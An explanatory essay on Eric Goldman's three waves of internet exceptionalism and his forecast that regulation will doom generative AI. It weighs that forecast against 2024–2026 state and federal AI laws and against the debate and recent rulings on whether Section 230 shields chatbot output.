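# Eric Goldman on internet exceptionalism and legal immunity for generative AI

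## Goldman's three waves of internet exceptionalism

Internet exceptionalism means applying more lenient or harsher legal rules to the internet than to comparable offline activity. The leading American example is Section 230, a 1996 statute (47 U.S.C. § 230) that generally protects online services from liability for content someone else provided. Lawyers call this kind of protection intermediary immunity because it covers the service that carries the content, while the person who created it can still be liable.

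Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has worked on internet law since the dot-com boom, first as a Silicon Valley lawyer and then as a scholar and blogger. He is one of Section 230's most prominent defenders, and in Santa Clara Magazine's *The Internet's Last True Believer* (2023) he said he fell in love with the internet and never fell out of it. In 2009 he sorted the special rules for the internet into three waves. In 2024 he extended the scheme to generative AI (systems that produce new text, images or other content in response to a prompt). He argued that lawmakers were treating it harshly without first giving it the friendly start the internet had, which grew out of two libel suits.

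### The law before 1996

American libel law treats publishers and distributors differently. A newspaper that repeats a libel is liable as though it had written the words, because its editors choose what goes in. A bookshop, library or newsstand is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that it was circulating something defamatory. In the early 1990s it was unclear whether an online service was more like a publisher or a distributor.

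In 1991, a federal trial court in New York took up the question in *Cubby v. CompuServe*. CompuServe sold subscribers access to thousands of information sources, including Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism. Rumorville called a rival publication a "new start-up scam", and the rival sued CompuServe and the newsletter's publisher. In the edited opinion reprinted in *Software & Internet Law*, a set of law-school readings, the court relied on the facts that an outside contractor ran the forum that carried Rumorville and that CompuServe had no chance to read an issue before it went up. The court likened CompuServe to a library and dismissed the libel claim because the company neither knew nor had reason to know of the statements.

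Prodigy, a competing service, fared worse. In October 1994 an anonymous user of its "Money Talk" bulletin board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, of fraud in its stock offerings. The firm's president later pleaded guilty to financial crimes, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours Section 230, notes. Prodigy's users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many for staff to read. But the company had advertised itself as a family-oriented service, ran software that screened messages, and had "Board Leaders" who removed posts that broke its guidelines. In May 1995 a New York state trial court held that these choices amounted to editorial control and made Prodigy a publisher.

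Under these rulings, a service that never looked at its users' posts could hope for a bookshop's protection, while one that removed some posts risked a newspaper's liability for the rest. Goldman calls this the moderator's dilemma. The Prodigy judge considered the worry that services would stop moderating but rejected it because the market might pay them for the extra risk. In support, the judge cited an article by Eric Schlachter, which is Goldman's former name according to his curriculum vitae (Goldman, 2025).

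The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995) reports that Stratton Oakmont dropped its $200 million suit in late October 1995 and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to have the ruling overturned. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden had already put an amendment before the House in August, where Cox called the decision "backward". The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) quotes the conference report on the final bill, which listed overruling the Prodigy decision as one of the section's specific purposes. The amendment became law in February 1996.

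### What Section 230 provides

The central sentence of Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, is "No provider or user of an interactive computer service shall be treated as the ..." Courts have applied "provider or user of an interactive computer service" to websites, internet access companies, libraries with public terminals, and individuals who repost someone else's article. Because none of them can be treated as the publisher or speaker of information that others provide, plaintiffs can no longer use the theory that had worked against Prodigy.

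The immunity is limited by the definition of "information content provider", which includes anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content. A service that helps to write a post is therefore a content provider too, and has no immunity for what it wrote. Courts distinguish helping from hosting with the material contribution test, in which they ask whether the service contributed to what makes the content unlawful or only displayed it.

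A separate provision protects services that remove material in good faith because they find it objectionable. The statute offers no defence against federal criminal charges, intellectual property claims or certain privacy claims, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for some sex trafficking cases.

Suppose a reader writes to a local newspaper and falsely accuses a builder of cheating customers. The builder may have a case against both the reader and the newspaper if the newspaper prints the letter, but can sue only the reader if the newspaper posts it on its website. The Congressional Research Service cites a similar 2015 decision, in which an Illinois appeals court applied Section 230 to a letter to the editor on a newspaper's site.

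The courts soon extended the immunity further than was needed to protect Prodigy. In 1995 someone posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and listed the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received threats and complained to AOL, which took down the first advertisement, but others replaced it. He sued, arguing that once he had warned AOL, it was at least a distributor that knew about the posts. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 1997, and most other appeals courts followed it, though some recent rulings have read the statute more narrowly. Under *Zeran*, a website that ignores a warning is immune from a libel suit that a bookshop could lose for doing the same. Online services therefore ended up better protected than either of the offline businesses to which the early courts had compared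 them.

### The 2009 essay

*The Third Wave of Internet Exceptionalism* (2009), a short editorial Goldman wrote for his university's magazine, discusses that gap between online and offline law. The first of his three waves is utopianism. Goldman says that in the mid-1990s some people imagined the internet would escape the problems of older media, and some regulators treated it more favourably than those media because they were afraid of spoiling it. Section 230 is his main example. He calls it "clearly exceptionalist" because it favours online providers over offline publishers even when the two publish identical content.

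In the next wave, paranoia, regulators still wrote special rules for the internet, but these were now harsher than the rules for similar activity offline. Goldman's example is internet hunting. In 2005 a Texas website, Live-shot.com, let paying customers remotely control a rifle on a game farm, where an employee could override their commands. The owners wanted to reach people who could not otherwise hunt, such as paraplegics. The Los Angeles Times' *Online Hunting Firm Is Now the Quarry* reported in April 2005 that the site had served two customers, while lawmakers in California, 14 other states and Congress were moving to shut it down. Texas outlawed the practice and the site stopped. By the time Goldman wrote, more than three dozen states had banned internet hunting, and California had also banned internet fishing. The Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Map of State Internet-Hunting Laws*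 puts the number of states with internet hunting bans at about 42 as of 2024.

Goldman overstates his case when he complains that regulators "never explained" why shooting an animal over the internet is worse than shooting one in person. He himself quotes a California senator, Debra Bowen, who objected that internet hunting takes no hunting skill and turns live animals into targets in a video game. In BetaNews' *Maryland Moves to Ban Net Hunting* (2006), a Maryland senator and hunting enthusiast similarly says that the practice "flies in the face of the hunting ethic". The Humane Society and the National Rifle Association, which are seldom on the same side, both backed his bill. So lawmakers did give a reason, and it concerned a real difference between the two activities. Goldman's better point is that this reason depends on unstated assumptions about what hunting is and what counts as fair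 play. If a visitor standing at the fence may shoot the same deer on the same farm, skill and sportsmanship are weak grounds for banning only the remote version.

Proliferation is the third wave, which gives the essay its title. Regulators stopped writing rules for the internet as a whole and began writing them for each new technology on it, such as blogs, virtual worlds and social networks. Some proposals would have required Facebook and MySpace to verify users' ages, combat sexual predators and suppress content that promotes violence. Such rules would treat social networks differently from both offline businesses and other websites.

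Goldman writes that internet exceptionalism is "not inherently bad", since in some cases the internet really is different and the law should reflect that. But he argues that most special rules have no such justification and come from panic. He therefore says that before regulators legislate, they should "articulate how the Internet is unique, special or different" and then explain why those differences support a special rule.

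Section 230 has to meet this test like any other special rule. Goldman counts it as exceptionalism and lists it among the rules that distort competition between online and offline firms, in this case to the website's advantage, but the essay never applies both steps of the test to it. Goldman (2019) defended the statute more fully ten years later in *Want to Kill Facebook and Google?*, describing the immunity as an implicit financial subsidy to everyone who republishes other people's content online. He conceded that it helps the giants but argued that it helps their challengers more, because a startup can launch without first paying for a large moderation staff or setting aside a large sum for legal costs. There is some evidence for this in a 2019 study by Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology site Techdirt, which the Cato Institute cites. In the study, 28 per cent of social media startups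 succeeded, against just under 8 per cent of startups in digital music, where copyright law gives much weaker protection. Music startups also have to pay for licences, however, so the liability rules cannot account for the whole gap.

The subsidy argument bears on the second step of the test but has little bearing on the first. Lower entry costs would also help a new print magazine, and nobody proposes to excuse print magazines from libel law. Prodigy raised the difference that matters in 1995. A newspaper can read each of the few letters it chooses a day, but a bulletin board with 60,000 daily messages cannot operate if someone has to approve every one.

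### Periods or attitudes

The scheme is weaker as history. Goldman dates the turn to paranoia to "later in the 1990s", but his example comes from 2005. He could have used a 1998 law that made it a crime, punishable by up to six months in prison, to make material harmful to minors available on the World Wide Web for commercial purposes unless the site took steps to keep children out. An earlier statute is a bigger problem for the sequence, because it enacted the internet's most favorable rule and some of its most hostile ones on the same day. The Communications Decency Act contained both Section 230 and criminal bans on indecent material online, two of which the Supreme Court struck down in 1997.

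Proliferation is also a different kind of category, since it describes how narrowly regulators target their rules, whereas utopianism and paranoia describe how they feel about a technology. A narrow rule could be generous or severe, although the social network rules in the essay all impose burdens. The waves make more sense as attitudes that can coexist, with one or another dominant at a given time. This matters for the later argument about AI, because if the internet never had a period of pure goodwill, a new technology that meets early hostility is less unusual than the word "waves" suggests.

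Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, asked in *Is Internet Exceptionalism Dead?* (Wu, 2011) what the internet is supposed to be an exception to. In the 1990s many people believed that states could not control it. Wu and Jack Goldsmith had disputed that belief in an earlier book, arguing that every network depends on people and machines that the police can reach, and China's example had since supported their argument. Wu judged that this version of exceptionalism "has weakened and may be dead". He still thought the internet was exceptional as a way of moving information, because anyone could publish on it and nobody owned the whole. But he called even that "a close call", noting that American radio had been open to amateurs in the 1920s and that national chains increasingly controlled it by the 1930s. He concluded that exceptionalism "cannot be assumed, but must be defended".

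Although Wu was writing about the network and not the law, his point complicates Goldman's test. Goldman asks regulators to justify a special rule before they enact it, but his essay doesn't call for them to review it afterward. If the internet's differences can fade, as radio's did, a rule that was justified in 1996 might not be justified later.

By 2018 many critics thought the differences had faded. Cynthia Khoo, a Canadian technology and human rights lawyer, suggested in Policy Options that a fourth wave might be under way, which she called repudiation. She wrote weeks after Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified before Congress, and she thought much of the anger at the large platforms was well justified. But she warned against saying "good riddance" to special treatment. The early internet had given marginalised people an audience and political influence they could not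 get elsewhere, and she thought many of those who wanted it to "mature", especially the copyright and cable industries, mainly wanted their old position back.

Repudiation in the strict sense would mean putting the internet back under ordinary law. American Affairs' *The Myth of Internet Exceptionalism* (2021) comes close to proposing this. Businesses normally have a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to their customers, and the article proposes that platforms keep Section 230's protection only if they take such steps against unlawful conduct. It also asks Congress to make platforms adopt and publish moderation policies, set up complaint and appeal procedures, and disclose figures on how they use them. Newspapers owe no such duties to people whose letters they decline to print, so by Goldman's definition this part of the plan is still internet exceptionalism, of the kind that treats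 the internet more harshly than other media.

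## Goldman's argument that regulation will destroy generative AI

Goldman (2024) predicted in *Generative AI Is Doomed* that a "regulatory tsunami" would overwhelm generative AI and might wipe it out. He first gave the paper as a lecture at Marquette University Law School in April 2024, about a year and a half after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT made the technology popular.

Goldman says that in the mid-1990s lawmakers often admitted they could not foresee what the internet would become, so they held back from regulating it. If they had written their limited understanding into law, he argues, many later uses of the internet could never have developed. He thinks lawmakers in the 2020s understand generative AI no better, but they are legislating early and in bulk. He expects their rules to write this poor understanding into law and deprive the public of some or all of the technology's benefits.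 He expects people to lose its two main uses, which are producing content and doing research. Generative AI lets people without training draw, write or code, and a chatbot can find material that a keyword search would miss.

### Why AI got a colder welcome

Goldman offers four explanations for why generative AI was received differently from the early internet, and he thinks all may be true. Science fiction writers had rarely imagined anything like the internet, whereas decades of books and films had shown AI turning on people. The public of the 1990s was enthusiastic about technology, but by 2022 many people were angry at it and at the big companies that sell it. Politics had also become more partisan. Any tool that publishes content has to favour some of it over the rest, so each party can find examples of bias and demand rules that help its own side.

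Goldman's last explanation is that generative AI already has large incumbents, whereas the leading online companies of the mid-1990s were fairly small. OpenAI had raised more than $13 billion by the time of the lecture, and Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Amazon were also spending heavily on generative AI. Goldman argues that rich companies often welcome regulation because they can afford to comply and their challengers can't. For the same reason, he thinks they may agree to pay copyright owners for training material even where the law doesn't require it.

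Pethokoukis accepted all four explanations in *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI*, a sympathetic essay from 2024. A reader commented under the essay that lawmakers may treat AI differently because it is more dangerous, or will be, and they need to act before the dangerous systems arrive. Goldman's explanations are all about mood and politics, and he doesn't consider that lawmakers might have a good reason, even though his own 2009 test for special rules depended on that kind of reason. He also assumed in 2024 that generative AI "isn't autonomous at all", which is no longer true now that companies sell the same models as agents that carry out tasks on their own.

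Goldman then adds a legal difference, which matters more to his forecast than the other four. Besides blocking lawsuits, Section 230 overrode conflicting state laws, so state legislators had little reason to write rules for sites that host users' posts. In 1997 the Supreme Court gave internet speech the highest level of First Amendment protection. Congress has passed no statute like Section 230 for generative AI. Goldman also doubts that the courts will protect AI output as strongly, partly because nobody has settled who counts as its creator.

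If generative AI has neither protection, Goldman expects three kinds of bad law. Ignorant laws are based on a misunderstanding of the technology or passed in response to a panic. Censorial laws control what a model may produce, and partisan laws steer its answers on subjects such as vaccines, abortion and transgender issues. He thinks the number of laws would also do damage, since every state can write its own. He cites a software trade group's count of more than 400 AI-related bills in state legislatures in the first 38 days of 2024, six times as many as in the same period of 2023.

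### How hands-off the 1990s were

Goldman quotes Congress's stated policy in 1996 of keeping the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation" to show how restrained lawmakers once were. The phrase comes from Section 230, which became law in the same act as the criminal bans on indecent material. On the day President Clinton signed the act, John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, in which he told governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace. American Affairs recounts that Barlow wrote it to protest against the new law, though people often remember it as an expression of 1990s optimism.

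Goldman's other main piece of evidence has the same problem. He quotes the Supreme Court's description of the internet as a "unique and wholly new medium of worldwide human communication" from *Reno v. ACLU*, the 1997 decision that struck down the indecency provisions. The Court had occasion to praise the internet only because Congress had tried to censor it. The justices left the ban on obscene material in place, and Congress passed a criminal law on material harmful to minors a year later.

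Congress therefore did not leave the internet alone, though it came closer to doing so in business regulation. Pethokoukis quotes the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who points out that the United States never created a "Federal Computer Commission" and relied on older laws and agencies instead. The indecency provisions also covered only one category of speech, whereas Goldman fears rules on everything a model does.

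The internet did get an open decade, but the courts supplied some of the restraint that Goldman credits to regulators. This changes his argument without defeating it. Congress passed a harsh law in 1996 despite public enthusiasm for technology, and the courts struck it down under the First Amendment. For AI, lawmakers' attitudes may likewise matter less than whether judges strike down their worst laws.

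The early signs from the courts are mixed. A federal court declined to block a California law requiring developers to publish information about their training data, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), an overview by the startup advocacy group Engine. In August a federal judge was still considering whether to suspend Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. Elon Musk's AI company xAI had challenged the ban with the Justice Department's support, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

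### Whether early rules last

Goldman's best example of short-sighted legislation is the European Union's AI Act. Its drafters had worked on it for years, but their nearly final text in 2022 did not consider generative AI, and they had to add it in a hurry. The episode supports his view that lawmakers can't see what is coming, but it also shows them correcting a mistake before the law took effect.

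Pethokoukis thinks such corrections are rare. He says the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, has delayed American energy projects for decades with little reform. In Colorado, by contrast, a broad 2024 law on high-risk AI systems never took effect. It would have required risk management programmes and impact assessments, but legislators delayed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a law centred on notice and disclosure. They were under pressure from an xAI lawsuit that the Justice Department had joined. A startup with five employees could not have applied that pressure, so the reversal offers only limited reassurance to the firms Goldman worries about.

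Section 230 was an early rule, written by people who did not foresee social networks, and Goldman thinks it served the internet well. His objection must therefore be to early restrictions, not to all early legislation.

### The wave of state laws

States have continued to introduce AI bills. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracker run by a firm that follows state politics, lists 635 AI-related bills in 2024, 99 of which became law, and 1,208 in 2025, 145 of which became law. Engine puts the 2026 total at more than 1,500 bills in 45 states.

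Such totals exaggerate the threat. MultiState counts bills on study committees, education budgets and self-driving cars, and even "right to compute" bills, which protect the use of computing power. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counted only bills that could affect how private companies develop or deploy AI. Its report *The State of State AI* (2025) puts the 2025 total at 210 bills, of which 20 had passed. Goldman's 400 bills were also "AI-related", so we cannot tell from that figure how many would have restricted generative AI.

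The number of new laws may have stopped growing. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025 and 159 in all of 2025. But *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes the vast majority of the 2025 bills as harmless and finds numerous substantive ones in 2026.

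State lawmakers were most active on companion chatbots in 2026. Brennen counts 14 new laws on these and similar products, six in states under full Democratic control and eight in states under full Republican control. Most build on earlier laws in California and New York that require a warning that the chatbot isn't human and measures to address self-harm and sexual content involving minors. These laws don't fit Goldman's prediction of partisan regulation. The parties disagree about details such as age checks, but they share a concern unrelated to how chatbots answer questions about abortion.

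A new Tennessee law comes much closer to what Goldman feared. According to Engine, the law makes it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support, lets people sue for $150,000, and allows courts to order that a model be shut down or retrained. Read literally, Engine's description would cover almost any general-purpose chatbot.

California, New York and Illinois have enacted separate laws for frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws require developers to adopt safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require outside audits from 2028. In November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed going further, with emergency power to shut down AI systems and a cap on self-improving AI, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *Newsom pitches California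 AI rules as US template*.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Goldman was most clearly wrong about the federal government. In 2024 he called it an "ivory-tower fantasy" to think that regulators would take any affirmative step to shield generative AI. The next year Republican senators tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Core Points' *The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork*, a critical essay on the industry's lobbying, notes that the attempt failed 99–1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

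In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. AI founders and investors were delighted with the administration's approach, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). But Brennen notes that the administration had recently restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national security grounds.

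None of these measures is a statute. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state laws without a statute. If so, the measures are a weak substitute for Section 230, which could override state law because Congress enacted it.

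Federal pressure seems to have redirected the states more than it stopped them. By July 2026, 29 states had passed AI laws, down from 39 a year earlier, but the number of laws had fallen by only a tenth. Brennen found no simple link between a state's restraint and either its governing party or the broadband money it stood to lose. Legislators turned towards child safety and data centres, which the president's order had marked as acceptable subjects for state law.

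In Congress, the main proposal has become less protective of the industry. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have stopped states from targeting the development of AI models for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, bars new state obligations on developers only in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. In November, Trahan called for a version that would leave stronger state laws in place. Democrats take control of the House in January, so companies are unlikely to get the single lenient standard that Goldman says Section 230 gave the internet.

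### Destroyed, or only diminished

Regulation has not wiped out generative AI. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. In *AI regulation is coming to your state*, Hartley (2026) cites an estimate he made with co-authors that 30 to 40 per cent of the American workforce uses generative AI at work.

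Goldman set no date, so he could reply that the worst is still to come. In August 2026, for example, the European Commission gained the power to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the market and to fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. But he said in 2024 that the tsunami had already begun, and people have since adopted both uses he expected it to eliminate.

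Goldman has also put the forecast in milder terms. In *Why Generative AI is Doomed*, the blog post announcing the lecture, he called the title "provocative" and said that advocates of regulation were "likely to overshoot their mark". When a law journal published the lecture the following year as *Generative AI is Doomed*, Goldman (2025) still predicted in the abstract that regulation would "limit or even negate" the technology's benefits.

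A milder claim is that compliance costs will leave only a few large firms, which will innovate less and charge more. On this account, regulators will then distrust those firms' power and add more rules, raising costs again. Engine says that a startup with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology and communications firms, warns that inconsistent state laws can raise costs and make new products harder to develop. Both groups speak for companies that would bear the costs, but compliance costs could plausibly drive out small firms, because reading twelve statutes costs a small firm about as much as a large one.

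It is much harder to show that regulation has caused concentration. In 2024, before most of these laws existed, Goldman called generative AI a "Sport of Kings" because of the money needed to compete. The cost of building the models was reason enough to expect an industry with a few giants in 2026.

The other milder claim, that regulation will deprive the public of useful applications, is partly true already. Maine has banned therapy chatbots, and Colorado has restricted AI in mental health therapy. Legislators meant to stop these uses, however, and whether the public has lost anything depends on how well the chatbots treat people. Goldman also worries that regulation will prevent some applications from being invented. He admits that we will "never know what could have been", so this part of the forecast is nearly impossible to check.

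### Whether incumbents want regulation

Events in 2026 lend some support to Goldman's argument about incumbents. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois frontier law after opposing similar bills. Engine warns that such laws may suit the largest developers but still affect the startups that build on their models.

In November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed binding rules for frontier developers in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices, and the government could block dangerous training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry bending regulation to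 serve itself.

Sacks makes the same accusation Goldman made against OpenAI, and there is a case for it. Anthropic can pay for evaluators and testing out of its existing business, while a new frontier developer would have to pay before it had many customers. Established companies would also have the most influence over what the tests measure. But the plan is aimed at frontier developers, so Anthropic would have to obey it and most startups would not. The waiting period would hurt the leading company most. Goldman is right that OpenAI's support for regulation does not prove the rules wise, but a company's self-interest doesn't prove them unwise either. It matters more whether the rules spare small developers and reduce a real danger.

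Incumbents also don't all want the same thing. xAI challenged the Colorado and Minnesota laws in court. Core Points observes that technology companies call the spread of state laws an existential threat, yet in 2025 industry advocates first sought a ten-year ban on such laws without offering federal rules in return. If the companies had thought the state laws could destroy them, they would have had good reason to offer a compromise.

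## Does Section 230 already cover what an AI system writes?

If Section 230 already protected AI companies, they would hardly need a separate immunity. Section 230 covers only content that other people create, so the dispute is about who creates what a chatbot writes. Goldman listed four possible answers in his 2024 lecture but did not choose one.

If the company that operates the model is the creator of the output, the company publishes it as a newspaper publishes an article. The company has a newspaper's liability and First Amendment rights, but no immunity under Section 230. If the user is the creator, the model has only carried out instructions. The user bears some or all of the liability, and Section 230 protects the company as it protects a website that hosts a post.

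The operator and the user might also be co-creators, though Goldman finds no clear precedent for this. On a plain reading, the operator would then lose the immunity, because the statute excludes anyone responsible for the content even "in part". Or perhaps nobody is responsible for creating the content. The operator would still have trouble using Section 230, which requires "another" content provider, but a victim would also struggle to show that anyone had made the statement.

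The operator clearly gets the immunity under only one of the four answers, and the right answer may vary from one output to the next. If someone tells a chatbot to write a review accusing a builder of cheating customers, the accusation comes from the user. But a user who only asks whether the builder is reliable is not the source of a false reply that the builder has a conviction for fraud.

### The Roommates.com test

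Courts already had a test, called the material contribution test, for content that a website and its users produce together. It comes from a 2008 decision about Roommates.com, a site that matched people looking for shared housing. The site required users to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation, whether they had children, and what they wanted in a roommate by choosing from drop-down menus. Fair housing groups sued, arguing that the questions broke laws against discrimination.

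The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 did not protect the menus, because the site had required answers that might be unlawful and so had helped to develop them. The site kept its immunity for anything users typed in a blank box for additional comments. The court had not yet decided whether the site broke the law, according to WILMap, a Stanford database of rulings on intermediary liability. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2008) warned website owners that they could lose the immunity if they contributed materially to illegal content instead of providing "neutral" tools.

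Under the test, the words "in part" have a narrower meaning. A site that corrects the spelling in a libellous post has helped to write it but has added nothing libellous, so it should keep its immunity. The test is harder to apply to a chatbot. Its prompt box is blank, like the comment box on Roommates.com, but Roommates.com displayed what users typed, whereas a chatbot writes new text in response.

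### The argument for coverage

Jess Miers, a former student of Goldman's, thought the comment box was the right comparison. Her March 2023 Techdirt article, *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*, argues that ChatGPT writes nothing until a user prompts it, does not encourage unlawful requests, and composes its replies from information that other people put on the web.

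Miers had precedents for arguing that Section 230 covers what a language model writes. A federal appeals court had applied the law to the snippets that Google automatically displays under its search results, because they derive entirely from the pages they describe. Another court had protected autocomplete, which suggests the rest of a search query. The court reasoned that a suggestion shows only that other people have connected a name with certain terms. Miers argued that a language model likewise rearranges what others have written. She accepted that a company would probably lose the immunity if it programmed unlawful answers into its model.

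Miers also worried that, without immunity, independent developers could not afford the lawsuits and malicious users could prompt a model to produce unlawful text and then sue over it. Companies might even have less reason to build safeguards, since imperfect ones would not prevent lawsuits.

Section 230 is itself exceptional treatment, so when Miers wrote that generative AI "does not demand exceptional treatment", she was asking for AI companies to share an exception that other online services enjoy. One reason for that exception does apply to AI companies, because nobody can check a chatbot's replies in advance any more than Prodigy could read every post. Unlike a chatbot's replies, however, the posts on Prodigy were written by its customers.

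The comparison with snippets also fails in the cases where victims most need a remedy. A snippet repeats what someone wrote on an existing page. By Miers's own account, ChatGPT continues a text in a plausible way based on its training, and a plausible continuation may be something that nobody wrote. When a chatbot invents a fraud conviction, it is not passing on a third party's accusation.

### The argument against coverage

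The technology policy scholar Matt Perault (2023) had reached the opposite conclusion a month before Miers, in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*. He found it hard to imagine a court deciding that a model that drafts text on request plays no part in developing the content. He pointed out that Twitter does not draft its users' tweets. He thought the immunity might still apply where a model only ranks search results or picks out passages to highlight.

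Perault did not welcome this conclusion, because he expected the lawsuits to discourage startups. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* describes an article by Louis Shaheen, a lawyer who thinks the statute's wording does shield AI companies but that the result is harmful. So at least some people in this dispute are not simply reading their preferences into the text.

Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, side with Perault. Cox said in 2023 that when someone challenges content ChatGPT created, "Section 230 will not be a defense", and Wyden agrees, according to Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*. Their opinions do not bind judges, who have to interpret the words Congress passed, but their agreement carries some weight because neither man is hostile to the immunity. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same thing during a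 Supreme Court argument in February 2023, remarking that AI "generates poetry" and "generates polemics". He was setting up a question about recommendations, and the Court never ruled on the point.

*Sorry Sydney*, by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, disputes the claim that a model only passes on what it has read. It gives the example of a person who watches conspiracy videos on YouTube and then makes a video repeating their libels. That person is liable for the new video and cannot blame YouTube. The group also argues that an AI company loses Section 230 immunity even if the company, the user and the people who wrote the training text are all co-creators. That is too broad, because under the material contribution test a co-creator can keep immunity if it adds nothing unlawful. But the argument holds when a model invents a criminal conviction, because the model adds the unlawful part.

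Eugene Volokh, a law professor who studies free speech, raised a different objection. He warned in 2023 that immunity for AI libels would leave the victim with no recourse "against anyone", as Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* recounts. Under Section 230, the victim of a libel posted on a website can still sue the person who wrote it. But if a chatbot makes up the libel, the user may have asked an innocent question, and the people who wrote the training text never made the accusation.

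Section 230 already leaves some people without a practical remedy, because many posters are anonymous, like the one who accused Stratton Oakmont. But someone is still liable in those cases, even if the victim cannot find them. Volokh's point is weaker where the user asked for the lie and then published it, because the victim can sue the user.

By January 2026 Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, had changed her mind. She told Reason that chatbots are "tightly controlled, expressive systems reflecting the intentions of their developers", and that they do more than remix other people's text because their answers express the developers' own editorial framing. She concluded that providers at least partly create the answers and so fall outside Section 230, though she wants a new immunity designed for AI.

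In 2023 she emphasised what goes into a model, and she now emphasises the company's control over what comes out. That control explains a chatbot's tone and refusals better than its mistakes, since no developer intends a false accusation. But immunity under the statute depends on who is responsible for creating the content, and a company can be responsible for a result it did not intend. Her new position also helps AI companies in one respect, because they have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection if their models' answers are the companies' own expression.

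### Two rulings on one day

The leading American rulings so far concern adverts. On 24 March 2026 Richard Seeborg, chief judge of the federal trial court for northern California, decided two similar cases against Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In both, fraudsters had used Facebook and Instagram adverts to draw people into WhatsApp groups, where they promoted a Chinese penny stock. Meta filed a motion to dismiss each suit, asking the court to end it at the start. At that stage the court assumes that the plaintiff's alleged facts are true.

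The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* had bought shares that became nearly worthless. They alleged that fraudsters used three of Meta's advertising tools to produce at least 86 versions of adverts featuring Savita Subramanian, a well-known strategist at Bank of America. Two of the tools arranged and recombined material, while the third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to write text and make images.

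Seeborg's order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), describes a Reuters journalist's test of that tool. The journalist asked for an advert offering 10 per cent weekly returns. The tool supplied several and also wrote new lines promising "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written such things without the fraudsters' prompting, but wrote that the "language is still the creation of Meta". He denied Meta immunity and let the negligence and aiding-fraud claims proceed.

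The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Northern District of California, 2026) were financial professionals whose names and faces fraudsters had used in adverts. One stock recommended by a fake John Suddeth lost about 90 per cent of its value within minutes. The plaintiffs said that the fraudsters alone had made the adverts and that Meta's algorithms had spread them. Judge Seeborg called this "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". He held that Section 230 barred most of the claims, dismissed the rest for other reasons, and allowed the plaintiffs to file a new complaint.

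The cases came out differently because the lawyers alleged different things. The fraudsters in *Suddeth* also bought their adverts through Meta's Ads Manager, which includes the AI tools, and may have used them, but nobody alleged this in the complaint. Future plaintiffs therefore have a reason to look for some AI contribution to whatever harmed them.

The *Bouck* ruling is also narrower than its headline suggests. Section 230 is a defence that Meta had to establish, so the plaintiffs only needed to allege facts that put it in doubt. Seeborg did not find that Meta's AI had written the adverts that deceived the plaintiffs, and the Reuters test showed only what the tool could do. Katten, a law firm that advises advertisers, points out in its *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) that the decision does not bind other courts.

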